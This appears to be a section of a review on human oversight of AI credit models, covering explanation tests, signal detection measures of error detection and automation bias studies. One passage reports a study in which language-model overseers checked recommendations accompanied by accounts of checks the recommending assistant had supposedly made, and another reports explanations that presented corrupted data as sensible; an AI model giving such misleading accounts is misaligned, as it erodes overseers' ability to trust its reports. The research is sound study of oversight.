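Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used only language models as judges in *Quality Without Usefulness*, so their description of written explanations as "trust heuristics" is not a finding about people. The judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had also written the explanations. They assessed a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and they always saw the forecast and the data behind it. In the comparisons relevant here, they also saw how much each feature had influenced the forecast, with or without a written explanation.

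The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. In the counterfactual test, the judges predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to three important features. They were right 53 per cent of the time without the explanation and 58 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Another task, which the researchers call forward simulatability, asked the judges how far the forecast was from the household's true consumption. This measured whether they could estimate the model's error, so it was not a forward-prediction test in the usual sense.

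On that task, average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation and 3.95 with one. With an explanation written for a different week, it was 3.90, but the increase over no explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. Simply having text to read may therefore have been enough to make the judges more confident.

The worst result came when the researchers corrupted the past consumption figures and asked the judges whether the forecasts were reliable. The judges identified 30 per cent of the bad forecasts as unreliable without explanations, and only 15 per cent with them. The explanations described the absurd figures as if they made sense. The judges also accepted slightly more of the good forecasts with explanations (98 per cent) than without (95 per cent), so the explanations may have made them readier to accept any forecast.

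Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be swayed even more, since fluent writing tends to impress them. Confidence rose much more among Hong and Roth's volunteers, which fits that suspicion, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The electricity experiments are good evidence about how two language models judge forecasts, but a bank can learn rather little from them about its staff.

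### Could a predictor model replace the loan officer?

The main argument for predictor models is that they can answer enough questions to detect small gains. Hong and Roth's volunteers made about 700 predictions per round, while Mayne and colleagues' predictor models made roughly 400,000 pairs of predictions. Most experiments with people are too small to detect a gain of five points, and a provider with twenty drafts of an explanation can't recruit thousands of loan officers to compare them.

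Predictor models may also be good enough to rank explanations, even if they misestimate the size of the gain. Mayne and colleagues' five predictors agreed fairly well on which models wrote the most helpful explanations (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). This result and the high agreement between GPT-4 and the crowd workers in 2023 suggest that a predictor can judge what follows from a text. If an explanation implies nothing about the next applicant, testing it on a capable predictor should reveal that before anyone runs an experiment with people.

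However, a predictor can also fail to improve because it was already good. In Mayne and colleagues' results, the predictors that were more accurate without explanations gained less from them:

| Predictor model | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Gain (points) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | +11.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | +10.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | +11.3 |
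| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | +4.8 |

It is not clear which of these models most resembles a loan officer. The choice of model more than doubles the gain here, and it determines whether Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations produce a gain or a loss. A first step would be to choose a model that is as accurate as the officer when neither sees explanations, but two readers can be equally accurate and still make quite different mistakes.

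Some of the gain from explanations may come from correcting mistakes that predictor models make but people don't. When a model gave the same answer to both cases in a pair, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 per cent of the time. Explanations reduced this to 20 per cent. Hong and Roth noticed the opposite bias in their predictor models, which tended to predict that the first answer would be repeated. An explanation that corrects either bias will score well, but it won't help a person who never had that bias.

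Automated tests can also give conflicting results. In their later comparison, Hong and Roth trained small models on the explanations instead of showing them to a predictor. The two methods gave similar rankings for step-by-step reasoning, but not for the templates that quoted influential parts of the passage. Hong and Roth leave open how closely language models' predictions match people's.

The only direct comparison of gains also counts against using AI in place of human test-takers. The volunteers improved by two points, while GPT-4.1 would have improved by about seven even if it had been forced to choose. This was one small experiment, and the volunteers saw only some of the questions that GPT-4.1 did, so the result is not conclusive. But a provider who wants to use the larger figure should have to justify it, especially since automatic faithfulness metrics had already failed to predict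 which of Colin and colleagues' heatmaps would help people.

A sensible provider could use predictor models to discard bad drafts and to search for explanations that mislead. It could then give loan officers a sample of the same questions, with the same rules about guessing, and check whether the explanations that helped the predictors most also helped the officers most. If they did, the provider could rely on predictors to test later small changes to the wording, and repeat the check whenever it replaced the model or the predictor.

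Even an AI predictor well matched to the bank's human reviewers would help the bank evaluate only the explanations. The AI reads the ninetieth file as carefully as the first, and it isn't rushed by colleagues waiting for it to finish. The bank must assign oversight to competent people, and it can't establish their competence by testing an AI instead.

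## Predicting a model's output and catching its errors

A loan officer who correctly predicts nearly all of a model's outputs on a well-designed test may still fail to notice when the model is wrong. An error is a mismatch between the model's output and the right answer, and the test measures only whether she can predict the output.

### Two loan officers

Marta has studied the bank's scoring model so closely that she can predict any applicant's score, but she has no view of her own about who will repay. When the model gives a seasonal worker 510 and refuses him, she expected that score, and would have expected it whether or not he was going to repay. She predicts the model's wrong outputs as accurately as its right ones, so her predictions can't help her tell them apart. She would get perfect marks on any prediction test, even one in which half the outputs were wrong, without catching any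 errors.

Jonas has handled loans for twenty years but does not know how the model works. He knows that seasonal workers often miss payments in winter and catch up in spring, so he objects to the refusal.

Marta can master predicting the lending model's output and still be unable to catch its errors. If the model is usually right about who repays, learning to predict it teaches her something about lending. But what she learns only lets her reproduce the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. To catch an error, she needs information that the model lacks or misuses.

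Workers in one study resisted a model's real errors on the job, though nobody had first trained them to predict its output. The study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), covers a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a model showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time, a technical fault fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, which made some of the scores wrong. The workers followed the model's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Presumably they learned things from the call and the family's records that the faulty score did not reflect. The pattern was weaker where the fault had made the score too high, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly off.

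### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Unlike Marta and Jonas, most overseers know a little about the model and a little about the task. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether helping such overseers predict a model also helps them correct it, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Some saw a "clear" model, with its formula on display, and others saw only its output. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. The two-feature formula was short enough to work out on paper:

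price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, people saw ten practice apartments and then twelve more. For each of the twelve, they predicted the model's output, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were odd. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's formula gives it a price of $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. A one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of similar size comes to about $880,000.

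People with the clear two-feature model predicted its outputs significantly better than the other groups did. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. On apartment 12, people with clear models moved less far from the inflated price than people with hidden ones. Apartment 11, with two bathrooms, showed no significant difference of this kind. The later experiments changed the design to find out why:

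| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people with a clear model correct apartment 12 less? |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes (*p* = .003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes (*p* < .001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before they saw the model | No significant difference (*p* = .85) |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody predicted the model, and half saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning (*p* < .001), no with it |

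Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is overload, where people busy with a formula overlook the strange number of bathrooms. The other is anchoring, where a number people already have in mind influences their estimate. Someone who had correctly predicted that the model would say $1.5 million still had that figure on the screen when giving their own price. People who couldn't see the model's workings tended to predict a lower figure, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so their predictions were wrong but closer to a sensible price.

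Anchoring on one's own prediction can't fully explain the difference, which persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a prediction. The warning removed the difference, which fits overload better than anchoring. The bank could therefore show its officers the factor list and also flag unusual files.

The experiments show that the display that made a model easiest to predict could also make its mistakes harder to correct. They don't show that people who predict well miss more errors, because the result for apartment 12 in the first experiment pools both clear models, and people with the clear eight-feature model were the worst of all at predicting. The experiments used lay people, one simple kind of model and very few odd apartments, so the size of the effect in a bank is unknown.

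A pilot for the third experiment had a result closer to Marta's problem. People priced each apartment before seeing the model's price for it, but they had already seen the model's prices for earlier apartments. Those with the clear two-feature model came closer to the model's unseen price than the others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had picked up the formula, and call this a possible benefit of simple models. It is a benefit for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people. But an overseer who has started to think like the model is less able to check it independently.

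### A tie on the prediction test

A provider might use prediction tests only to choose between two designs for the officer's screen. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the design people do better with on a prediction test is also the one they do better with at work.

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right three times in four. Its explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and decided for themselves whether the fat content was above that share.

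| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|--|--|--|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicted the AI's output about equally well with either explanation, but in the decision experiment they resisted wrong advice much more often when they saw similar plates than when they saw the ingredient list (*p* = .01). In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could quickly spot the mistake by comparing the plate with the four photographs. Most people preferred the similar plates in the prediction experiment, but most preferred the ingredient list in the decision experiment.

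Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results. They suspect that attention explains the mismatch, because people would have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer but could make a decision by accepting the answer without reading the explanation. When 11 other people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, their preferences resembled those from the prediction experiment.

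The 15-point difference rests on only about 195 answers for each kind of explanation, since each person saw three wrong answers with each. Because the experiments recruited people separately, they can't show whether the individuals who predict best also catch the most errors, so they are more relevant to a provider choosing between two screens than to a bank choosing between two officers. A provider that relied on the prediction test would have judged the screens equally good and missed this difference.

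### Sensitivity and response bias

To compare officers' error detection directly, the bank needs more than a count of the errors each one catches, because an officer who objects to everything catches them all. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It separates sensitivity, which is how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily she calls an output wrong given a certain amount of evidence.

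Both come from two proportions. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs that she flags. The usual formulas, as in Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, are:

sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent.

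The formulas assume that every output gives the overseer some impression that it is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs, but the two kinds overlap. She flags an output when the impression passes her threshold. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, and *c* is how far her threshold is from their midpoint. A negative *c* means she flags readily, and a positive *c* means she flags only when the impression is strong. Marta flags right and wrong outputs equally often, whatever her threshold, so her *d*′ is zero.

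An example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows how accuracy alone can mislead. Two people try to recognise faces they have seen before, in a set where half the faces are new. The first recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16 per cent of the new ones. The second recognises 98 per cent and wrongly claims to know 50 per cent. Their accuracy is 84 and 74 per cent, but *d*′ is about 2 for both, because their memories are about equally good and the second person says "yes" more readily.

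The same article warns against testing people on only one kind of item. If a bank slips faulty files into an officer's pile and counts how many she catches, it learns only her hit rate, *H*. It must also count how often she objects to files that the model got right. If she catches all of 25 planted errors, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. A standard remedy is to count half an error as missed, which gives an *H* of 0.98.

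Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The tester has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and false alarms for unfair outputs, because neither is defined without one.

Response bias can shift while accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Participants were looking for themes rather than AI errors, so the experiment doesn't measure oversight directly. But it suggests that a provider that looked only at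 how often officers were right could change how readily they object to a refusal without noticing.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose the bank's model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 50 are wrong. An officer flags 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones, and reverses every decision she flags:

| | Reversed | Left alone |
|--|--|--|
| 50 wrong decisions | 30 corrected | 20 still wrong |
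| 950 right decisions | 95 spoiled | 855 still right |

She has caught most of the model's errors, but total errors have risen from 50 to 115. Her *d*′ is 1.53, and her *c* of +0.51 means she is fairly reluctant to overrule the model. Errors still rose because she overruled a tenth of the model's right decisions, which are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumbers all the wrong ones.

The condition for her to help is easy to derive. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong. Of *N* decisions, she corrects *N* × *p* × *H* and spoils *N* × (1 − *p*) × *F*. Overriding reduces errors only if the first number is larger, which means

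*H* / *F* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

With *p* at 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The officer's ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. To reach 19 while still catching 60 per cent of the errors, she would have to flag no more than about 3 per cent of the right decisions.

The better the model, the harder this condition is to meet. The same officer would have these results with models of different quality:

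| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Ratio *H* / *F* needed | Errors after she overrides |
|--|--|--|
| 10 | 99 | 103 |
| 50 | 19 | 115 |
| 100 | 9 | 130 |
| 200 | 4 | 160 |
| 500 | 1 | 250 |

She helps only with the two worst models. The last row also shows the result a tester would get from an experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. She would be right 75 per cent of the time and halve the number of errors, which would look like excellent oversight. The bank needs to know *H* and *F* separately to work out the effect at its own model's error rate.

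She could try to be choosier about which files she flags. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the threshold as a likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more likely an impression is to come from a wrong decision than from a right one. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold in this example is also 19. Assuming, as is usual, that her impressions of right and wrong decisions follow two normal curves of equal width, she would flag about ten files at this threshold. She would correct six and spoil three or four, and errors would fall from 50 to about 47. Changing her response bias in this way would keep her from adding errors overall, but she would need greater sensitivity to remove many of them.

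The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm, though. If leaving one of the model's errors in place does *k* times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the officer needs a ratio of only 19 / *k*. Her ratio of 6 is enough once *k* exceeds about 3.2. A *k* that high might be realistic if most of the model's errors are wrongful refusals of people who badly need the money.

Laux and Ruschemeier suspect that the AI Act leans this way. They argue that because Article 14 singles out automation bias, providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage overseers to overcorrect. One could read that as a decision to accept some human error for the sake of human control. In the example, 95 applicants would lose the right decision so that 30 others could get it.

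The officer can also flag a file without reversing the decision. Of the 125 files she flags, 30 (24 per cent) contain errors, compared with 5 per cent of all the files. If a second officer examines the flagged files properly before anyone changes a decision, the false alarms take time to check, but no applicant need lose a loan because of them.

A study of AI overseers shows how misleading a hit rate alone can be. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks that the recommending assistant had supposedly made. The overseers caught 99 to 100 per cent of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the account was. But as the accounts grew longer, the share of right recommendations that the most suspicious overseer rejected rose from 58 to 96 per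 cent. For two Claude models, that share hardly changed. At the bank's error rate, even a 58 per cent rejection rate would mean wrongly rejecting 551 of every thousand decisions. The overseers could always see the evidence of each error, so their hit rates would probably be lower in harder cases.

### Where knowing the model helps

Suppose Jonas is right about 80 per cent of applicants, regardless of whether the model is right. If he reverses every decision he disagrees with, the final decisions are his own, and he makes 200 errors where the model would have made 50. He needs an independent view to catch the model's errors, but he also has to know when to prefer it to the model's.

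Knowledge of the model can supply this. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed and that 30 of the model's 50 errors concern them. Jonas learns of this weakness and overrides the model only when he disagrees with it about a self-employed applicant. He corrects 24 errors and spoils 14 right decisions, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to 40. His overall *H* / *F* ratio rises from 4 to about 33, and his *d*′ from 1.7 to 2.1, even though he judges applicants no better than before.

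This is the best argument for teaching overseers how a model behaves, and there is some support for it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of student tests, giving them 20 minutes for 82 answers. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak. These are opinions from workshops, and they don't show that the second approach catches more errors.

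Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed apartment 12 by reading the model's formula and seeing that it would overprice extra bathrooms. They had to know both that the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom and that a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment isn't worth that much. Their participants could see the formula and probably knew enough about bathrooms, but many didn't connect the two until a warning prompted them to look.

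A prediction test measures only the first kind of knowledge. It can show whether Jonas expects the model to refuse a self-employed applicant, but he needs to know whether the refusal is likely to be wrong. The test would be closer to his job if he had to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had some of their workers make this kind of prediction, and feedback made them better at it. A bank could do the same with its officers, using loan files for which it knew the right answers.

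Even an officer who recognises a fault may not know how to correct it. Walter (2023) describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation helped more of them identify the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. Walter concludes that spotting poor advice and correcting it are separate skills. An officer can correct a wrong yes-or-no decision by reversing it, but correcting a credit limit also requires finding the right figure.

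### Handover, error detection and synergy

How much this matters depends on what the bank wants from its overseers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate action to keep the risks of using an AI system for a given job acceptably low. Overseers may intervene on the basis of professional judgement, established criteria or the law. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, the officer who turned 50 errors into 115 was ineffective, unless the errors she corrected were much more harmful than the ones she introduced.

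Gaube and colleagues list three ways oversight can reduce harm, in order of difficulty. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Being able to predict a model's normal behaviour helps a person spot abnormal behaviour. If a database fault sets an applicant's income to zero, as happened to some inputs in Allegheny County, Marta can work out from the paper file what score the model should have given and see that the one on her screen is different. Jonas might put the strange score down to the model's usual bad judgement. A tester could measure how well people spot such faults by planting a few corrupted scores among genuine ones.

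Prediction helps less when the model is working as designed but conditions have changed. Suppose the largest employer in town closes. Marta can still predict every score, but she can't tell from the scores that they no longer mean what they did. To notice this, she would need to know what data the model learned from and what has changed since.

Error detection is harder because the overseer has to find individual wrong outputs from a system that otherwise works, and decide whether to override them. Gaube and colleagues add that success depends on the overseer's ability, how detectable the errors are, and whether the available interventions work. Prediction helps people who already know the subject work out where to look, as it did for Jonas, but it doesn't help people who can't recognise an error when they see it.

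Synergy is the most demanding. The overseer has to correct the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, often enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Meeting the condition on *H* / *F* ensures only that they do better than the model. Jonas achieves synergy once he knows about the self-employed applicants. He and the model together then make 40 errors, compared with 50 for the model alone and 200 for Jonas alone. Before that, he was just as good at spotting bad refusals but was making the bank's decisions worse. To find out which kind of officer it has, the bank would have to count the errors made by the model alone, the officer alone and the two together, on files where it knows the right answer.

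## Automation bias and how it is measured

Jonas's independent view of an applicant protects the bank only if he keeps using it after he sees the model's recommendation. If automation bias leads him to rely on the model automatically or too much, he may accept a recommended refusal without opening the payment history, even though he knows that seasonal workers catch up on their payments in spring.

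An officer can accept a wrong refusal for other reasons. He may be so tired that he would have made the same mistake with a paper file and no model, which is ordinary inattention. He may trust the model more than its record warrants, which is overtrust. Overtrust is an attitude, so an officer who has it might still check every file, and one who distrusts the model might still follow it at the end of a long afternoon. Or the officer may have sensibly followed a model that is nearly always right when nothing in the file suggested a mistake. An observer who sees an officer follow a wrong output can't tell the reason from that one decision.

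Inattention is the hardest of these to separate from automation bias. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate attention. On this account, a biased officer is also inattentive, but he would have paid more attention without the model.

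### How much deference is reasonable

Someone who cannot improve on an accurate model's outputs does best by accepting all of them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore want researchers to test whether an oversight method outperforms deferring to the model every time. Deference is a bias only when it exceeds what the evidence supports, so defining automation bias requires a benchmark for how much deference is warranted.

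Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose Jonas puts an applicant's chance of defaulting at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then warns of a high risk, and people who default are six times as likely to get this warning as people who repay. Under Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by six, which gives 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. If Jonas moves to 80 per cent, he has given the model too much weight relative to his own information, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias. Moving only to 40 per cent would give the model too little weight, which they call automation neglect.

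The calculation assumes that the warning is new information to Jonas. But his own estimate and the model's warning may both be based on the same missed payments. Among applicants with that payment record, defaulters might be only twice as likely as the others to get the warning. The odds should then rise to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent, and if Jonas still moves to 60 per cent, he has counted the missed payments twice.

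### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before it became a concern with credit models. An early definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

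In 1999, Skitka and colleagues tested people on a simulated flight task. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both kinds of error from aviation and monitoring tasks that used non-AI systems.

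A loan officer commits an error of commission by following an AI's advice to refuse a seasonal worker who would have repaid. If the bank also has software that flags suspicious payslips and it fails to flag a forged one, an officer who doesn't look at the payslip commits an error of omission. The two errors are harder to distinguish when a system reports on every case. If an AI labels a scan normal and the doctor then misses a torn ligament, the doctor has both followed wrong advice and missed something the AI failed to flag.

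### Counting the errors that advice caused

To measure automation bias, an experimenter plants wrong outputs and sees what they do to people's decisions. It isn't enough to count how many planted errors get through, because people would have got some of those cases wrong without any advice. Suppose the bank tests one group of officers on 400 files with the model's output, and a similar group on the same files without it:

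| | Correct without the model | Correct with the model |
|--|--|--|
| 40 files the model gets wrong | 32 (80%) | 24 (60%) |
| 360 files the model gets right | 288 (80%) | 331 (92%) |

Officers with the model accept 16 of its 40 errors. But officers without it make 8 mistakes on the same files, so the advice causes only about 8 of the 16. It also prevents 43 mistakes on the other files. These officers show automation bias, but they still decide much better with the model than without it.

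Measured automation bias can depend heavily on the comparison used. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience evidently helped, but the drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the right suggestions presumably raised the scores used for comparison.

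Researchers can also measure automation bias by tracking whether individuals change their answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes up a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count "negative consultations", in which a person gives the right answer and then switches to the system's wrong one. This requires people to answer before they see the system's output, which may itself reduce the bias. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both lay people and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Such a test would therefore underestimate automation bias at a bank whose officers normally see the score straight away.

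Researchers can avoid this problem by having people judge the same cases twice, with and without the system, if the two sessions are far enough apart. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) left at least four weeks between sessions in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. They also used real errors, choosing brain scans so that commercial software raised at least one false alarm on half of them.

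Another design shows everyone the same wrong output but tells some people that a human produced it. The difference between the groups measures how much more people defer to AI than to a colleague, but not how much they defer in total. An officer who accepts everything from both would show no difference. People may also assume that an AI is more accurate than a colleague, in which case it could be reasonable to defer to it more. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, addressed this by holding accuracy constant when they presented a diagnostic signal to 372 Danish doctors as either an AI prediction or the result of a common dipstick test.

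All these methods need cases with a known right answer. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job candidates, instead measured how intensively people verified the AI's output. A bank could do this for real loan files by logging whether the officer opens the payment history before accepting a refusal. But less checking is only indirect evidence of bias, because a good officer may skip the history when the rest of the file is clear.

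### Why a prediction test can't detect it

A forward-prediction test can't measure automation bias, because the officer predicts the model's output before seeing it, and the bias appears only after she has seen the output and has her own decision to make. A counterfactual prediction test does show her one output, but it rewards her for predicting what the model will do with an altered file and never penalises her for going along with a mistake.

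Two officers could each predict 85 per cent of the model's outputs even if one checks every refusal against the applicant's payment history and the other accepts every refusal without checking.

A tester could extend the test by showing the model's output after each prediction and asking the officer for a loan decision, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price apartments. But then the loan decision, rather than the prediction, would measure the bias, and the tester would still need to know how officers decide without the model.

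### One wrong mark, two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used the labelling design with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, and in the lenient version the student had one and deserved 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half read that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

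When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14 per cent. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22 per cent larger, based on a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers and puts the effect at 0.3 points. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

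Most of the gap therefore had nothing to do with AI, since teachers left much of the harsh mark in place even when a colleague had supposedly given it. The label still had some effect, which is surprising because teachers could find the fair mark by counting correct answers. Real marking is more ambiguous, and Goulas and colleagues accept that this could make teachers either more deferential or more independent.

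The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Even so, a bank should not assume that its most technically confident officers will be its best overseers. If the effect carried over to lending, officers would be slowest to correct the model when its assessment of an applicant was too harsh, which is the kind of error that harms applicants.

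The reason for the effect is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing the AI as competent. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. On average, the teachers were also mildly unwilling to let AI mark students' work. Their deference does not look like overtrust, and a questionnaire about trust would probably not have detected it.

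### What "45.5 per cent of errors" means

A 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues produced a much larger figure. Forty clinicians read 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. With the AI they made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those errors, or 45.5 per cent, the AI was wrong and the same clinician had read the scan correctly without it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites the experiment as an example of Article 14's provision on automation bias failing in practice.

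Accuracy still rose from 87 to 96 per cent, as the AI corrected 833 readings and misled clinicians in 132. The errors it caused made up 45.5 per cent of those left because it had removed so many of the others. If it had removed even more of the clinicians' own errors while misleading them just as often, that percentage would have been higher.

The same 132 readings can give three quite different impressions of how serious the bias was:

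| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|--|--|--|
| Share of all readings with AI | 132 of 8,000 | 1.7% |
| Share of errors with AI | 132 of 290 | 45.5% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses accepted by clinicians who were right alone | 132 of about 556 | 24% |

The last figure is the most useful for judging an overseer because it counts only the cases where the AI could have misled someone. It depends less on how often the AI is wrong, so a bank could use it to compare officers who work with different models. All three figures may be somewhat too high, because clinicians who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. The experiment had no second reading without AI to show how often this happens.

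Counting harm as a share of all readings also makes automation bias look small in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI. In 12 of these (0.2 per cent), they adopted a wrong AI diagnosis to the patient's detriment, while 477 readings went from wrong to right. The low rate of harm is reassuring about that system in that trial, but it is little evidence of how the pathologists would cope with a system that was wrong more often.

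### When the evidence contradicts the label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors stop following bad AI advice once they see the results. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups.

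In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second the drug was useless, and 70 per cent recovered either way. Doctors rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100 at the end:

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|--|--|--|--|
| Working drug (105 doctors): patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
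| Useless drug (118 doctors): patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The doctors still believed the labels after 60 patients, partly because following the labels deprived them of evidence. In the second experiment, a typical doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to easily notice that untreated patients recovered just as often as treated ones. Loan officers are worse off, because they rarely learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

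It is less certain that the AI was responsible, because no group of doctors worked without labels or with labels from a human specialist. In earlier experiments by the same team, labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to an AI misled members of the public in much the same way. The doctors also knew nothing about the system's accuracy and had no medical history to consult, so it was reasonable for them to believe the labels at first, but less reasonable to keep believing them. Vinas and colleagues expected doctors with a better opinion of AI to follow the labels more, but found no such link.

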